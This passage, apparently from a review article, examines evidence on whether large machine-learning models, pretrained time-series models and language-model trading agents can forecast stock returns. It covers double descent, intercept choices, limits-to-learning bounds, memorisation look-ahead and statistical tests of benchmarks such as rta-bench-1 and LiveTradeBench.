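As a model gains features, its error on new data often rises until there are about as many features as observations, then falls. In many applications the error also falls at the start, while the first few features capture real structure, so machine learning researchers call this pattern double descent.

The second fall doesn't require any signal. Suppose the features are independent, equally variable and useless for forecasting. If $\gamma$ is the number of features per observation, the expected error above the noise variance $\sigma^2$ in a large sample is

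$$\sigma^2\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} \;\text{ if } \gamma < 1, \qquad \sigma^2\,\frac{1}{\gamma-1} \;\text{ if } \gamma > 1$$

| Features per observation | Extra error, as a share of the noise variance |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 100% |
| 0.9 | 900% |
| 1.1 | 1,000% |
| 2 | 100% |
| 10 | 11% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |

Kelly, Malamud and Zhou's largest model has 1,000 features per observation. At that ratio, the extra error has nearly vanished because the forecasts are almost constant. A model can therefore improve as it grows without finding any pattern in the data.

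Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, found the same spike and second fall in error when forecasting real stock market returns, with training periods of 12, 60 and 120 months. At every model size, a model penalized so heavily that it could only forecast the average training return had a lower error. So the larger models improved only relative to other models that were overfitting.

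### A weighted average of recent returns

When there are more features than months, the ridgeless forecast has a simple form. Nagel writes it as

$$\hat{r}_{t+1} = w_1 r_t + w_2 r_{t-1} + \dots + w_{12}\, r_{t-11}$$

The regression weights past months so that their combined features match the current month's as closely as possible. It then applies the same weights to the returns that followed those months, so months that resemble the present tend to count more.

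The similarity between two months depends on how far apart their inputs are. Each pair of features contributes $\cos a \cos b + \sin a \sin b$, which equals $\cos(a-b)$, where $a$ and $b$ are the doubled sums for the two months. Averaged over many random draws, this becomes

$$e^{-2d^2}$$

where $d$ is the distance between the two lists of inputs. It is 0.61 at a distance of 0.5 and only 0.14 at a distance of 1.

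Most of the inputs change slowly, so last month is usually the most similar to the current one and gets the largest weight. The weights are also larger when the inputs have been calm, because the months are then more alike. The result is a momentum strategy (it buys after prices have risen) that takes bigger positions in calm periods. With decades of data, the same method could find similar months from long ago and average what followed them, but with 12 months it can use only the recent past.

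Nagel built a simple strategy of this kind without any random features:

$$\hat{r}_{t+1} = \frac{0.05}{v_t}\cdot\frac{12\,r_t + 11\,r_{t-1} + \dots + 1\,r_{t-11}}{78}$$

Here $v_t$ is the average variance of the 15 inputs over the 12 months. After allowing for this strategy and the market, about a third of the large model's extra return remained, and that remainder was no longer statistically significant. Almost all the gains from both strategies came before the 1970s.

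The model may still have learned momentum from the data. To check, Nagel first altered the returns so that rises tended to be followed by falls. In a second test, he kept the real returns but randomly reversed the direction of each change in the inputs. This removed much of the inputs' information about future returns but preserved how slowly the inputs moved and when they were volatile.

| Data | Information ratio, 12,000 features | Information ratio, simple strategy |
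|---|---|---|
| Actual returns and inputs | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| Returns altered to reverse | −0.19 | −0.43 |
| Inputs with randomly reversed changes | 0.23 | 0.39 |

(The first figure is below 0.296 because Kelly, Malamud and Zhou had divided returns by their recent volatility, which makes even unpredictable returns look slightly predictable.)

When the returns reversed, the model kept betting on momentum and lost money, although the loss fell just short of significance at the 5% level. The second test is more convincing, since a model that relied on the direction of changes in interest rates or dividends should have done much worse. The tested model could still have used the inputs' volatility, which the test left unchanged.

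Nagel also calculated the best the method could do if returns depended on 12,000 independent predictors. An investor who knew how returns depended on them would have a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.38, but one who had to learn this from 12 months of data would have an annual ratio of about 0.017. Even if returns had no noise, the second investor's annual ratio would be only about 0.10, because 12 observations reveal the relation in only 12 of its 12,000 dimensions.

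This calculation may understate how much the actual model can learn, because the model's features all come from the same 15 inputs and are far from independent. If returns depended mainly on the few combinations of features that vary most, the model could learn more from 12 months of data.

### Intercepts and useless inputs

Guo and colleagues focus on a more basic choice, Kelly, Malamud and Zhou's decision to leave the intercept out of their regression. The intercept is the constant term that lets a model forecast an average return whatever its inputs are. The features had nonzero averages, though, so their coefficients could serve the same purpose.

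Guo and colleagues compared three versions with 12,000 features over 1931–2020 to see how much this mattered. Centering a feature means subtracting its average over the training period, so it can no longer stand in for a constant.

| Version | Sharpe ratio, no penalty | Sharpe ratio, penalty of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| With an intercept, centered features | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| No intercept, original features | 0.40 | 0.46 |
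| No intercept, centered features | 0.18 | 0.12 |

A position based on the plain average of the last 12 monthly returns gave 0.43, and holding the market gave 0.51. With an intercept, the large model's returns had a correlation of 0.86 to 0.97 with those of the 12-month average, and the model's squared error was no lower. Without a constant of any kind, most of the model's success disappeared. The 12-month average is a momentum signal, so this explanation overlaps a good deal with Nagel's.

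The 12-month average doesn't fully account for the original version, which had no intercept or centering. Its correlation with the average was only 0.38 to 0.50, and the return left over after allowing for the average had a t-statistic of 1.8 to 1.9, which is suggestive but weak. After 1975, all these versions did worse than holding the market.

Guo and colleagues also replaced the features in each training period with a 12-month block of features from a random date, which had no connection with the returns. For this test they used the version with an intercept and chose the penalty from past data. Over 100 repetitions, the average Sharpe ratio was 0.43, the same as with the real features.

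The penalty also affects how large such a model really is. A common measure is the effective number of parameters:

$$1 + \sum_j \frac{d_j^2}{d_j^2 + z}$$

The 1 is for the intercept, and $d_j^2$ is the variance of the features along their $j$-th independent direction. With a huge penalty, a model with 1,000 features has about one effective parameter, while an ordinary regression on 15 predictors has 16. When the penalty was chosen using past data, the 12,000-feature model typically had about 2.5 effective parameters. Guo and colleagues proved that if the features contain no signal, the best penalty is infinite, which leaves only the average return as the forecast.

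### How strong the signal has to be

Random features may still be useful with more data and a suitable penalty. In *Is sophistication a panacea?*, Laguerre (2026) calculated how strong the signal must be at each penalty for ridge regression on random features to beat a forecast of zero. The model can beat that forecast if the true relation is concentrated in the patterns along which the features vary most, although a weaker signal requires a larger penalty. It never does if the relation is spread evenly over all the patterns the features can represent.

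From monthly US data for 1930–2020, Laguerre estimated that the signal variance was 0.68% of the noise variance, or an R² of about 0.7%. With that estimate, the penalty should be at least 0.0013. To guard against losing 99.99% of the signal after training, it should be about 0.14, a hundred times larger. This contradicts the advice to use a penalty close to zero, which Kelly, Malamud and Zhou had found to work well.

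The accompanying trading test is weak evidence that the model found any patterns. From 1990 to 2020, a strategy that used 600 features and ten years of training data, and could neither borrow nor sell short, was worth as much as a safe 8% a year to an investor with low risk aversion. The benchmark investor, who expected stocks to return zero and so kept everything in Treasury bills, earned 2.6%. A model that always forecast a modest positive return would have beaten this benchmark too, and the test didn't compare the strategy with simply holding the market.

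### Kelly and Malamud's reply

Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, respond that the criticisms have little bearing on their theory or results. They distinguish between "nominal" complexity, the number of features, and "effective" complexity, which also depends on shrinkage. The distinction fits the finding that 12,000 features can behave like a handful of parameters. It also means that performance that improves with the number of features doesn't necessarily improve with effective complexity.

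One defense of leaving out the intercept is that the average monthly return, about 0.7%, is close to zero. Guo and colleagues answer that the model used returns divided by their recent volatility, which average 0.16 with a t-statistic of 5. The intercept clearly isn't zero, and even 0.7% is large compared with most signals in this field. Another defense, according to *Virtue of Complexity* (2025), a set of Korean seminar slides, is that the omission keeps the model from merely learning momentum. If that was the aim, the omission didn't achieve it very well, since the simple momentum strategy follows the model closely.

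Kelly and Malamud object that Nagel designed his momentum strategy after seeing their results, and that no one had proposed it before. An investor choosing a strategy in 1930 might not have thought of it, so this is a reasonable objection to using it as a benchmark for profits. The objection is less relevant to whether the model learned from its inputs, because scrambling the inputs hardly changed the results.

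Kelly and Malamud had run their own scrambling test, using artificial inputs that moved as slowly as the real ones, and their strategy stopped working. But Nagel points out that these inputs had constant volatility, so the model could no longer take larger positions in calm periods. Together, the two tests suggest that the strategy depended on the inputs' volatility but not on the direction of their changes.

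The economist Daniel Buncic found that small models do as well as large ones if the forecasts from many random draws are averaged first. Kelly and Malamud reply that averaging many small models with different random features produces what is effectively a large model. They are right, since the combined forecast uses all the features. They also say that the small models have much lower information ratios, even where their Sharpe ratios are higher.

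### More stocks and longer training

The case for large models is stronger when they learn from thousands of stocks. In related work by Kelly, Malamud and others, portfolios built from random features of company characteristics did much better with 360 months of training data than with 12. For the market as a whole, 12 months of training data worked better than longer periods, which would be strange if the model were learning a stable relation. Nagel considers this difference a sign that the stock portfolios reflect real patterns. He doesn't dispute that large models can in principle beat small ones that leave out useful predictors.

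*The Virtue of Sparsity in Complexity* (Afsharhajari and Li, 2026) extended the stock portfolio tests to 432 million candidate factors (small portfolios built from random features), with 180 months of training data. One method used all the factors, and another selected at most 180. Using all of them worked better when there were fewer candidates, but as the number grew, its results leveled off while the selective method kept improving. At the largest size, the Sharpe ratios were 3.53 for all the factors and 3.59 for the selection. The difference is small, but it shows that searching a very large set of candidates can produce a fairly small model.

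### The limits-to-learning gap

In *Limits To (Machine) Learning*, Chen, Kelly and Malamud (2025) make the bolder argument that returns may be highly predictable even though every model they tried forecasts them badly. They first calculate how much error a model adds by fitting noise.

Ridge regression makes a forecast by adding up past returns with weights $k_s$ that depend only on the inputs. Since each past return is signal plus noise, $y_s = f_s + e_s$, the forecast is

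$$\hat{f} = \sum_s k_s f_s + \sum_s k_s e_s$$

The second sum is useless for forecasting. If the noise is independent with variance $\sigma^2$, the sum's variance is $\sigma^2 \sum_s k_s^2$. The limits-to-learning gap, $L$, is the average of $\sum_s k_s^2$ over the test months. A plain average of 12 returns gives each a weight of 1/12, so its gap is 1/12, or about 0.08. Copying a single past return gives a gap of 1, which is why the look-up model in Andreoletti's proof doubled the error.

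The total error also includes the noise in the return being forecast, and possibly some bias, so

$$\text{squared error} \ge \sigma^2(1+L)$$

Divide both sides by the total variance of returns. The left side becomes one minus the measured R², and $\sigma^2$ becomes one minus the true R², the score of someone who knows the signal:

$$1 - R^2_{\text{measured}} \ge (1 - R^2_{\text{true}})(1+L)$$

Rearranging gives

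$$R^2_{\text{true}} \ge \frac{R^2_{\text{measured}} + L}{1+L}$$

Suppose a model scores −5% and has a gap of 0.25. If there were no signal, fitting noise should have brought the score down to −25%. Something must have made up the difference, and the formula puts the true R² at

$$\frac{-0.05 + 0.25}{1.25} = 16\%$$

or more.

To test the formula, Chen and colleagues used real economic inputs to create artificial targets with a true R² of 0%, 25%, 50% or 75%. They trained ridge regressions with 100 to 20,000 random features on data from 1933–1989 and tested them on data from 1990–2024. The measured R² fell quickly as the models grew. The bound sometimes exceeded the true R², but it stayed below after a correction for sampling error. It also stayed below when the target was pure noise that alternated between calm and turbulent periods.

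They then applied it to market returns and 13 economic series, and got separate bounds for two kinds of random features, one based on the tanh function and the other on ReLU.

| Target | Lower bound, tanh | Lower bound, ReLU | Best measured R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market return | 9% | 19% | 2% |
| Treasury bill rate | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Earnings relative to price | 26% | 38% | 15% |
| Dividends relative to earnings | 67% | 41% | 42% |
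| Long-term government bond yield | 27% | 15% | 1% |

For market returns, the best ridge regression scored 1% and a more flexible method 2%. Even these scores came from the best of several settings, chosen after the test. Across all the targets, series with a higher tanh bound tended to have a higher measured R². This supports the method in general but is weak evidence about stock returns, where the bound and the measured score are far apart. Some of the other series are also easier to forecast because of how they are calculated. For example, the earnings figure is a sum over 12 months, so consecutive values share 11 of them.

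### Whether the bound holds for stock returns

A monthly R² of 20% would give an investor who knew the signal an annual Sharpe ratio of nearly 1.8, more than four times the market's. Competition should have removed so large a pattern, but Chen and colleagues answer that traders can't learn it either. This is possible, since Da and colleagues found a similar gap for individual stocks. But Laguerre's estimate of 0.7%, from similar predictors, is less than a tenth of even the lower bound. That estimate relies on a simple model of the signal and could miss a complicated relation, but a difference this large is a reason to examine the assumptions behind the bound.

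One assumption is that the noise has the same variance in the training and test periods. Suppose there is no signal, and the variance of the training noise is only a fraction $c$ of the variance of the test noise. The measured R² is then about $-cL$ instead of $-L$, and the bound becomes

$$\frac{L(1-c)}{1+L}$$

If the gap is 4 and the training noise has 25% less variance, pure noise would give a bound of 20%. Chen and colleagues try to avoid this by dividing each return by the volatility of the previous 36 months, which should remove most of the difference in variance. But their noise simulation didn't test a lasting change in volatility between the two periods, because its volatility kept returning to the same average.

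They also subtract the average return of the previous 36 months. That average is known in advance, so the difference is somewhat predictable even if returns are completely random. The average's variance is 1/36 of the return's, so someone who knew the past returns could get an R² of 1/37, or 2.7%. This is too small to explain the bounds, but it is larger than the best measured R².

The assumption that the noise is independent of the inputs in every month, including later ones, is harder to defend. It can't hold in stock data, because a surprise rise in the market this month immediately lowers the ratio of dividends to prices, which is an input for the next forecast. The latest market return is also an input. The simulations used artificial noise that had no effect on the inputs, so they don't show how much this dependence matters.

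The 9% and 19% are also the highest bounds from models of many sizes, so they are more likely to be too high than a single 95% bound. Together, these problems make the bounds weak evidence for a large true R², but they don't prove that it is small.

Kelly works for AQR Capital Management, an investment firm that may use similar techniques, and Malamud consults for it, so both have a commercial interest in showing that large models work. Anyone can check their formula, and they have published the code for it.

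### A test that could settle it

New returns would take too long to settle the dispute over the 12-month strategy. If the true information ratio were 0.3, an 80% chance of a significant result would require about 87 years of returns. A true R² of 9% would show up in less than seven years, but only if someone found a model that achieved it. Otherwise, Chen and colleagues could still say that the pattern is too hard to learn.

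A better test would apply the bound to an artificial stock market with no signal. Researchers would generate random returns with realistic changes in volatility, including lasting ones, and build prices from them. They would then recalculate the dividend ratios and other price-based inputs, so that surprises in returns affect later inputs as they do in real data. They would repeat the whole procedure, including the choice of the highest bound, thousands of times. If bounds of 9% to 19% appeared often, the result for the real market would not be evidence of a hidden signal. If they almost never appeared, the real result would be hard to explain without a hidden signal.

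## Pretrained models and AI traders tested on new data

The models in the last section learned only from US financial data, some from just 12 months of it. A pretrained model first learns from a huge collection of other data, which might make up for the short record of the series it has to forecast. Some pretrained models learn from many kinds of time series, such as electricity use and road traffic. Language models learn from text, so they can use news as well as past prices.

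Such broad training makes backtests less trustworthy, because the training data may cover the test period. The best evidence comes from returns after a model's training data end, but for recent models that period is only months long.

### Pretrained time-series models

Amazon's Chronos model divides each value in a time series by the average absolute value of the series and rounds the result to one of a fixed set of levels. It then predicts the next level from the earlier ones, as a language model predicts the next word. Google's TimesFM keeps the original numbers and processes them in short blocks. Both can forecast series outside their training data without further training, which researchers call zero-shot forecasting.

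A pretrained model should work on a new series if that series has patterns in common with those it was trained on. Electricity demand has daily and weekly cycles that persist because nobody can profit by removing them. Traders would quickly remove a cycle like that from share prices, so there is less reason to expect the training to carry over.

In *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance*, Rahimikia, Ni and Wang (2025) tested pretrained models on the next-day excess returns of US stocks from 2001 to 2023. They compared these models with CatBoost, which combines many decision trees. They also fine-tuned the pretrained models by training them further on stock returns, and trained new models from scratch on stock returns alone. The table gives results for models that received each stock's last 512 daily returns.

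| Model | Out-of-sample R² | Annual Sharpe ratio before costs |
|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | −0.03% | 6.39 |
| Chronos, zero-shot | −1.37% | 2.92 |
| Chronos, fine-tuned | −1.89% | −0.32 |
| Chronos, from scratch | −0.59% | 5.42 |
| TimesFM, zero-shot | −2.80% | −0.18 |
| Toto (another pretrained model), zero-shot | −110.78% | 6.10 |

The R² compares each model with a forecast of zero, and none of these models beat that forecast. With only five days of returns as input, zero-shot Chronos did far worse, with an R² of −46.86% and a Sharpe ratio of −3.99. A Sharpe ratio that negative means the forecasts contained information but had the wrong sign. Rahimikia and colleagues think the model forecast that recent moves would continue, when daily returns tend to reverse. An investor could have made money by trading against its forecasts, but would have had to know in advance that they had the wrong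 sign.

Models trained from scratch on returns did better than fine-tuned ones, even though they were much smaller. More varied training data also helped some of the smaller models. A small TimesFM trained on returns from around the world and series of company characteristics reached a Sharpe ratio of 7.62. Artificial series used in place of the company data gave comparable gains, so the extra series did not need to contain financial information.

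The models trained from scratch used only data from before each test year, but the public models' training data may have included part of the test period.

### A terrible R² and a high Sharpe ratio

Toto's squared error was more than twice that of a forecast of zero, yet trading on its forecasts gave a Sharpe ratio of 6.10. Each day the portfolio bought the tenth of stocks with the highest forecasts and shorted the tenth with the lowest, so its returns depended only on the order of the forecasts, whereas squared error depends on their size.

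Suppose the true signal explains a share $\rho$ of the variance of returns, and a model's forecast is always $c$ times the signal. Its R² is then

$$(2c - c^2)\,\rho$$

If $\rho$ is 0.1%, a forecast of the right size ($c = 1$) has an R² of 0.1%, and a forecast 34 times too large has an R² of about −109%. Both forecasts put the stocks in the same order, so the two portfolios are identical.

Making the same error on every stock has a similar effect. If stocks typically move 3% a day and a model's forecasts are all 3 percentage points too high, its R² drops by about 100 percentage points, but its ranking of the stocks does not change. The published scores do not show which kind of error Toto made.

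A very weak signal can produce returns like these before costs. By the calculation used earlier for monthly returns, a portfolio with half its positions long and half short would earn about 0.17% a day, or 42% a year, if the forecasts had an R² of 0.1% and the assets had a volatility of 3% a day. CatBoost's portfolio earned 47% a year, with a volatility of about 7%.

Trading costs would take most or all of this 47% annual return. It averages 0.19% a day, and the portfolio may replace most of its positions every day. At a cost of 0.4%, every model in the cost tables of Rahimikia and colleagues lost money, and at 0.2% only some made a profit. The gains also came mainly from small companies. CatBoost's Sharpe ratio was 12.69 for the smallest quarter of stocks and 0.16 for the largest quarter.

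### Pretrained models against "no change"

A single stock can't be ranked against others, so the size of the forecast matters. *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting* (Noguer i Alonso and Pereira Franklin, 2026) tests forecasts of the daily returns of Apple, Amazon, Google, JPMorgan and Meta over the next 20 trading days. It compares six pretrained models with five trained separately on each stock, using ten test periods between August 2024 and February 2026.

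A pretrained model had the smallest error of the eleven models in eight of ten comparisons, two for each stock. But for Apple, JPMorgan and Meta, even the best model had a larger average error than a forecast of zero. Only two results were significantly better than that forecast, Chronos for Amazon and a model called Moirai for Google, and the significance tests were not corrected for the number of comparisons.

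Noguer i Alonso and Pereira Franklin describe the gains over a forecast of zero as small, but Moirai's average absolute error for Google was 23% lower. If returns and errors were normally distributed, that would correspond to a daily R² of

$$1 - 0.77^2 \approx 41\%$$

By the formula in the trading section, this implies an annual Sharpe ratio of about 13 from a single, heavily traded stock. A fault in the test is more likely than a real pattern of that size.

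The most careful test so far is *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Forecast Index-Futures Returns?* (Upadhyay, 2026), which used five pretrained models to forecast returns 5 to 120 minutes ahead for futures on two US stock indexes, the Nasdaq-100 and the S&P 500. Upadhyay fixed the analysis plan before looking at any forecasts for the test data, which began in January 2025. He recorded a digital fingerprint of the plan on his own computer but did not file it with an outside registry, which would have been stronger evidence that he kept to the plan.

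Upadhyay tested the five models on four versions of the data, including prices, returns, and returns divided by recent volatility, at four horizons in two markets. None of the 160 combinations beat a forecast of no change, and the best had an average error 0.7% larger than that forecast's. Because part of the test period may overlap with the training data of models released during 2025, Upadhyay also tested 120 combinations on 39 days in September and October 2026, after every model had been released. None of those beat a forecast of no change either.

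The models also forecast moves when the direction was impossible to predict. Upadhyay gave them real data with the direction of each one-minute return chosen at random, and their forecasts were about as large as before.

Upadhyay planted a signal in the data to find out what the test could detect. When each minute's direction repeated the previous one 80% of the time, the models achieved roughly a third to a half of the possible improvement at five minutes. When the chance of repeating was below about 60%, even a forecaster who knew the rule rarely passed the test. Any real pattern is likely to be weaker than that, so the result rules out large gains but not small ones. He also calculated that, for many of the combinations, the data could not exclude a profit after costs.

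### A score that rewards a worthless rule

In one test, Upadhyay evaluated Kronos, a model pretrained on more than 12 billion records of financial prices. Its forecasts 30 minutes ahead had an average error 72% larger than that of a forecast of no change. But when he ranked the forecasts and the actual moves within each day, the average correlation between the two rankings was 0.19, which would normally be impressive.

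A simple rule, which forecasts that the price will return to its recent average, scored even higher, at 0.35. It would also score well on coin tosses. Suppose a price starts at 100 and moves up or down by one dollar on each of two tosses. The rule forecasts a smaller gain when the price is higher, so if the first toss takes the price to 101, it ranks the second move below the first. That ranking is right if the second move is a fall and tied if it is another rise, so it can never be wrong. The same holds in reverse if the first toss is a fall.

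The rule has no skill, because the next toss is still 50–50 at the time of each forecast. It appears to succeed because forecasts from the same day are compared with each other after the day is over. Upadhyay randomized the direction of real returns and still got about 95% of the rule's score. Rahimikia and colleagues avoided this problem by ranking different stocks against each other at the same moment.

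### What a language model remembers

A language model asked in 2026 to forecast returns for 2022 may have been trained on text about what happened that year. Researchers cannot remove this form of look-ahead by giving the model only data from before 2022, because the later information is already in the model.

Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, tested models' recall of past stock moves by asking how particular stocks had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving the models any data. The guesses of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves, and 75% were in the right direction. For periods after its training data ended, the correlation was 0.25, with a margin of error that included zero. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a correlation of 0.52 for 2022, and a small Llama model showed almost no correlation.

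A model does not always use what it has memorized. When Wang asked Luna to forecast from market data, adding the companies' real names did not improve its forecasts. But researchers cannot assume that a model will not use what it has memorized, and adding names may have a different effect with another prompt.

The simplest remedy is to test a model only on dates after its training data end, but this leaves a short test period. Replacing names and dates with codes makes it harder for the model to recall what happened, but it could still recognize March 2020 from a sharp fall followed by a quick recovery. Researchers can also train a language model only on text from before the test period, as in the study of company filings described earlier. This prevents the model from recalling the test period, but it requires a new model for each test date, usually one much smaller than the best commercial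 models. A live test also prevents recall, but researchers can't repeat the same test with a later model.

Backtests can also use news before it was published. Many match headlines to prices by date, so a headline from 4:05 p.m. counts as known at that day's 4 p.m. close. Wang tested a rule that bought a stock for one day after good earnings news and shorted it after bad news. With headlines matched by date, the rule earned 0.32% per trade. When it could use each headline only after publication and had to trade at the next open, it lost 0.07% per trade, so all of the apparent profit came from trading at prices set before the news was out.

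### The rta-bench-1 test

A trading agent is a program that regularly sends a language model prices, news and the current portfolio, and carries out the trades in the model's reply. Wang's rta-bench-1 tests such agents on three periods in the US market: a rise from January to November 2026, the slow fall of 2022, and the crash and recovery of 2020.

The agents could hold stocks in up to ten of 56 large US companies and could not borrow or sell short. They made decisions after the close of every fifth trading day, and their orders went through at the next open with realistic costs. In blind runs, the agents saw codes instead of company names and dates. Wang tested six models from four companies in a total of 91 runs. The table shows average returns in the blind runs.

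| | 2026 | 2022 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 7.8% | −3.7% | 0.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.3% | −8.4% | 13.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.2% | −5.3% | 16.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.1% | 0.4% | 25.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.4% | 1.4% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.6% | −1.6% | 10.6% |
| S&P 500 fund | 12.1% | −18.6% | 17.2% |
| Simple trend-following rule | 19.0% | −5.9% | 67.4% |

The agents lost less than the market in 2022 mainly because they kept much of their money in cash, which also reduced their gains in the other two years. In 2020 they sold during the crash and were slow to buy back. On average they had 69% of their money in stocks at the market's peak in February, 14% at the low in March, and only 42% at the end of June.

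The trend-following rule's 67.4% does not show that the rule works. Wang chose the 56 companies because they are large today, so the list leaves out companies that did badly after 2020. Holding equal amounts of all 56 would have earned 40.1% that year.

### Skill or exposure

To separate skill from exposure, Wang compared each run's daily returns with those of the market, small companies, growth stocks (here, the Nasdaq-100) and recent winners. Alpha is the part of the return that these four exposures do not explain. For example, an agent with half its money in an index fund would earn half the market's return, and this method would attribute all of that to market exposure.

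None of the 91 runs had a significant alpha. The largest t-statistic, positive or negative, was 1.79, and the average alpha was −2.3% a year. In the median run, market and style exposure accounted for 78% of the return, with each contribution measured by its size, ignoring its sign. For example, if the exposures contributed 7% and −1% and alpha contributed 2%, the sizes would total 10 points, and exposure would account for 8 of them, or 80%.

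A single run could not have revealed modest skill, because the typical standard error of a run's alpha was 7.2% a year, so only an alpha above about 14% would have been significant. The average alpha over all runs is more informative. Its 95% interval ran from −4.7% to 0.1%, almost entirely below zero. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because Wang treated the 18 combinations of model and period as independent, although all the runs in a period faced the same market.

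Wang separately tested the individual trades by replacing the stock in each of 9,101 decisions with random others from the same industry group on the same day. If the agents had no skill, a run's average decision should rank at the 50th percentile of these random versions. The average rank was the 54th percentile, which chance could easily produce. The stocks the agents sold beat the market by 0.32% over the next five days, so the agents would have done better to keep them.

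Luck also made the models hard to compare. When two runs of the same model over the same period differed only in the random seed, their returns ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. In 2026, the gap between the best and worst models' average returns was only 8.7 points. If the results of repeated runs are normally distributed, an average gap of 5.2 points means a standard deviation of about 4.6 points. It would then take more than 40 runs of each model to establish a 2-point difference between two models. Those extra runs would average out only the randomness in the models' answers, since every run would still depend on the same year of prices.

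### Whether the news helped

News is the main information a language model can add to past prices. All five models that traded regularly were more likely to buy stocks with good news, but the news score in their prompts had a rank correlation of only 0.004 with returns over the next five days. This shared tendency could matter if many investors used the models.

Wang then ran two of the models without any headlines. Their returns were 0.3 percentage points lower on average, with a 95% interval from −3.4 to 2.7. Giving each stock another company's headlines lowered returns by 2.2 points, also not a statistically significant change. These tests don't show that the headlines helped, though the intervals are too wide to rule out a useful effect.

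This is partly because the agents often traded hours after a headline, when the price had already reacted. Results might differ for small companies, whose prices react to news more slowly. The six models were also small or medium-sized, and each received one prompt per decision, with no tools or long-term memory. A larger model that could do its own research might trade better.

The agents followed instructions well. Telling Luna to keep at least 30% in cash when the market looked uncertain or risky cut the share of its money in stocks by about 30 percentage points and reduced its largest loss. None of the rules Wang tried improved Luna's choice of stocks.

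### Shorter tests that report profits

Several other tests have been more favorable to AI traders. In *When Agents Trade* (Qian, Peng and colleagues, 2025), four agent designs traded bitcoin, ether, and shares in Tesla and the drug company BioMarin for two months in a live test called Agent Market Arena. Qian and colleagues concluded that such agents can consistently beat buying and holding.

The agents' best result for Tesla was a return of 40.8% and an annual Sharpe ratio of 6.47. Holding Tesla throughout would have earned 46.9%, more than any combination of agent and model, with a Sharpe ratio of 6.00. The agents did better on BioMarin, whose shares fell. One design produced identical returns with all five language models it used, so the choice of model apparently had no effect on its trades.

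*LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) had 21 language models manage a portfolio of 15 US stocks for 50 trading days from August to October 2025. All made money, returning between 1.8% and 6.3%. The results do not include an index for comparison, but the S&P 500 rose by about 5% over the same period, and only four models gained more than 5%. On Polymarket, a website where people bet on events, 17 of the 21 lost money. A model's score on a general ranking of chatbots had almost no relation to its stock returns.

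To check whether the models were guessing, Yu and colleagues also calculated what the models would have earned if each decision had taken effect days late. On Polymarket, a delay reduced returns by about 2%. For stocks, a two-day delay raised returns very slightly, so this test gives no evidence that the timing of the stock trades helped.

*STOCKBENCH* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) backtested 13 language models trading the stocks of 20 large US companies over 82 trading days from March to June 2025. Holding equal amounts of all 20 stocks earned 0.4%. Eight of the models earned more, and the best earned 2.5%. These differences are small compared with the variation between runs. The standard deviation of the return was 1.7 percentage points for one model, Kimi-K2, and 3.9 for another.

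Every model's largest loss in StockBench was also smaller than the passive portfolio's. This may not require skill, since the agents started with only cash, and holding some cash reduces losses in a falling market. The results also depended on the choice of stocks. Kimi-K2 gained 1.9% with the standard 20 stocks but lost 4.6% when it had only five to choose from.

In Alpha Arena, run by the company Nof1 in October and November 2025, six language models each traded cryptocurrencies with $10,000 of real money for a little over two weeks. The winner, a Qwen model from Alibaba, gained about 22%, and GPT-5 lost more than 60%. The models could borrow to take larger positions, which magnifies the effects of both skill and luck. A spread this wide after two weeks is weak evidence of which model would win the next round.

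Longer tests that account for market exposure agree more closely with Wang's result. Wang cites KTD-Fin, a 2026 benchmark that hid the identities of Chinese stocks, in which most of the agents' earnings also came from market and style exposure.

### How long a live record has to be

The t-statistic depends on the annual Sharpe ratio, $S$, in the same way for a live record as for a backtest. For it to average 2, the record needs to last

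$$T = \left(\frac{2}{S}\right)^2$$

years. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5, somewhat better than the US stock market's long-run figure, therefore needs 16 years. Even then, it has only about an even chance of getting a t-statistic above 2, because the measured ratio is as likely to fall below the true one as above it. An 80% chance of a significant result takes about twice as long.

| True annual Sharpe ratio | Years for an average t-statistic of 2 | Years for an 80% chance of significance |
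|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 44 | 87 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 31 |
| 1 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.3 |

The best stock portfolio in LiveTradeBench had a Sharpe ratio of 2.64. Over 50 trading days, that gives a t-statistic of

$$2.64 \times \sqrt{\frac{50}{252}} \approx 1.2$$

which would not be significant even for a single model chosen in advance, let alone for the best of 21.

The best Tesla result in Agent Market Arena has a t-statistic of about 2.6, but simply holding Tesla, which rose by 47% over the period, gives 2.4. An agent has to beat a passive investment with the same exposure to show skill, and the difference in their returns, called alpha, is usually much smaller than the total return. In rta-bench-1, the standard error of alpha was 7.2% after a year of data, so an agent with a true alpha of 2% a year would need about 52 years of data for a t-statistic of 2.

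A short record can be enough to judge a strategy that makes many independent bets. A few months would be enough to detect a Sharpe ratio of 5 in the daily portfolios of thousands of stocks described above. An agent that holds ten large companies' stocks and changes some of them once a week makes far fewer bets, so judging its skill takes a longer record.

### The M6 competition

The M6 competition was a longer live test with many more competitors, and it ran for about a year from early 2022. Every four weeks, teams submitted forecasts and investment portfolios for 50 US stocks and 50 exchange-traded funds (funds that people can buy and sell like shares). Teams could use any method, including human judgment, and nobody could have seen the outcomes in advance. Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues describe the results in *The M6 forecasting competition* (2023).

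For each of the 100 assets, the teams had to estimate the chance that its next return would rank in the top fifth, the second fifth, and so on. The benchmark gave every asset a 20% chance of landing in each fifth. Only about 23% of the 163 teams beat it over the whole competition. A team with no information would do best by copying the benchmark, because any other forecast would worsen its expected score.

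In the investment part, the benchmark held equal amounts of all 100 assets, and the score was return relative to risk. About 29% of the teams beat it. Luck matters more here, because a randomly chosen portfolio can easily beat the benchmark for a year. Teams' forecasts also had little connection to their investments, so a good investment score was weak evidence that a team could forecast returns.

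## Why volatility, very short horizons and the weather are easier to forecast

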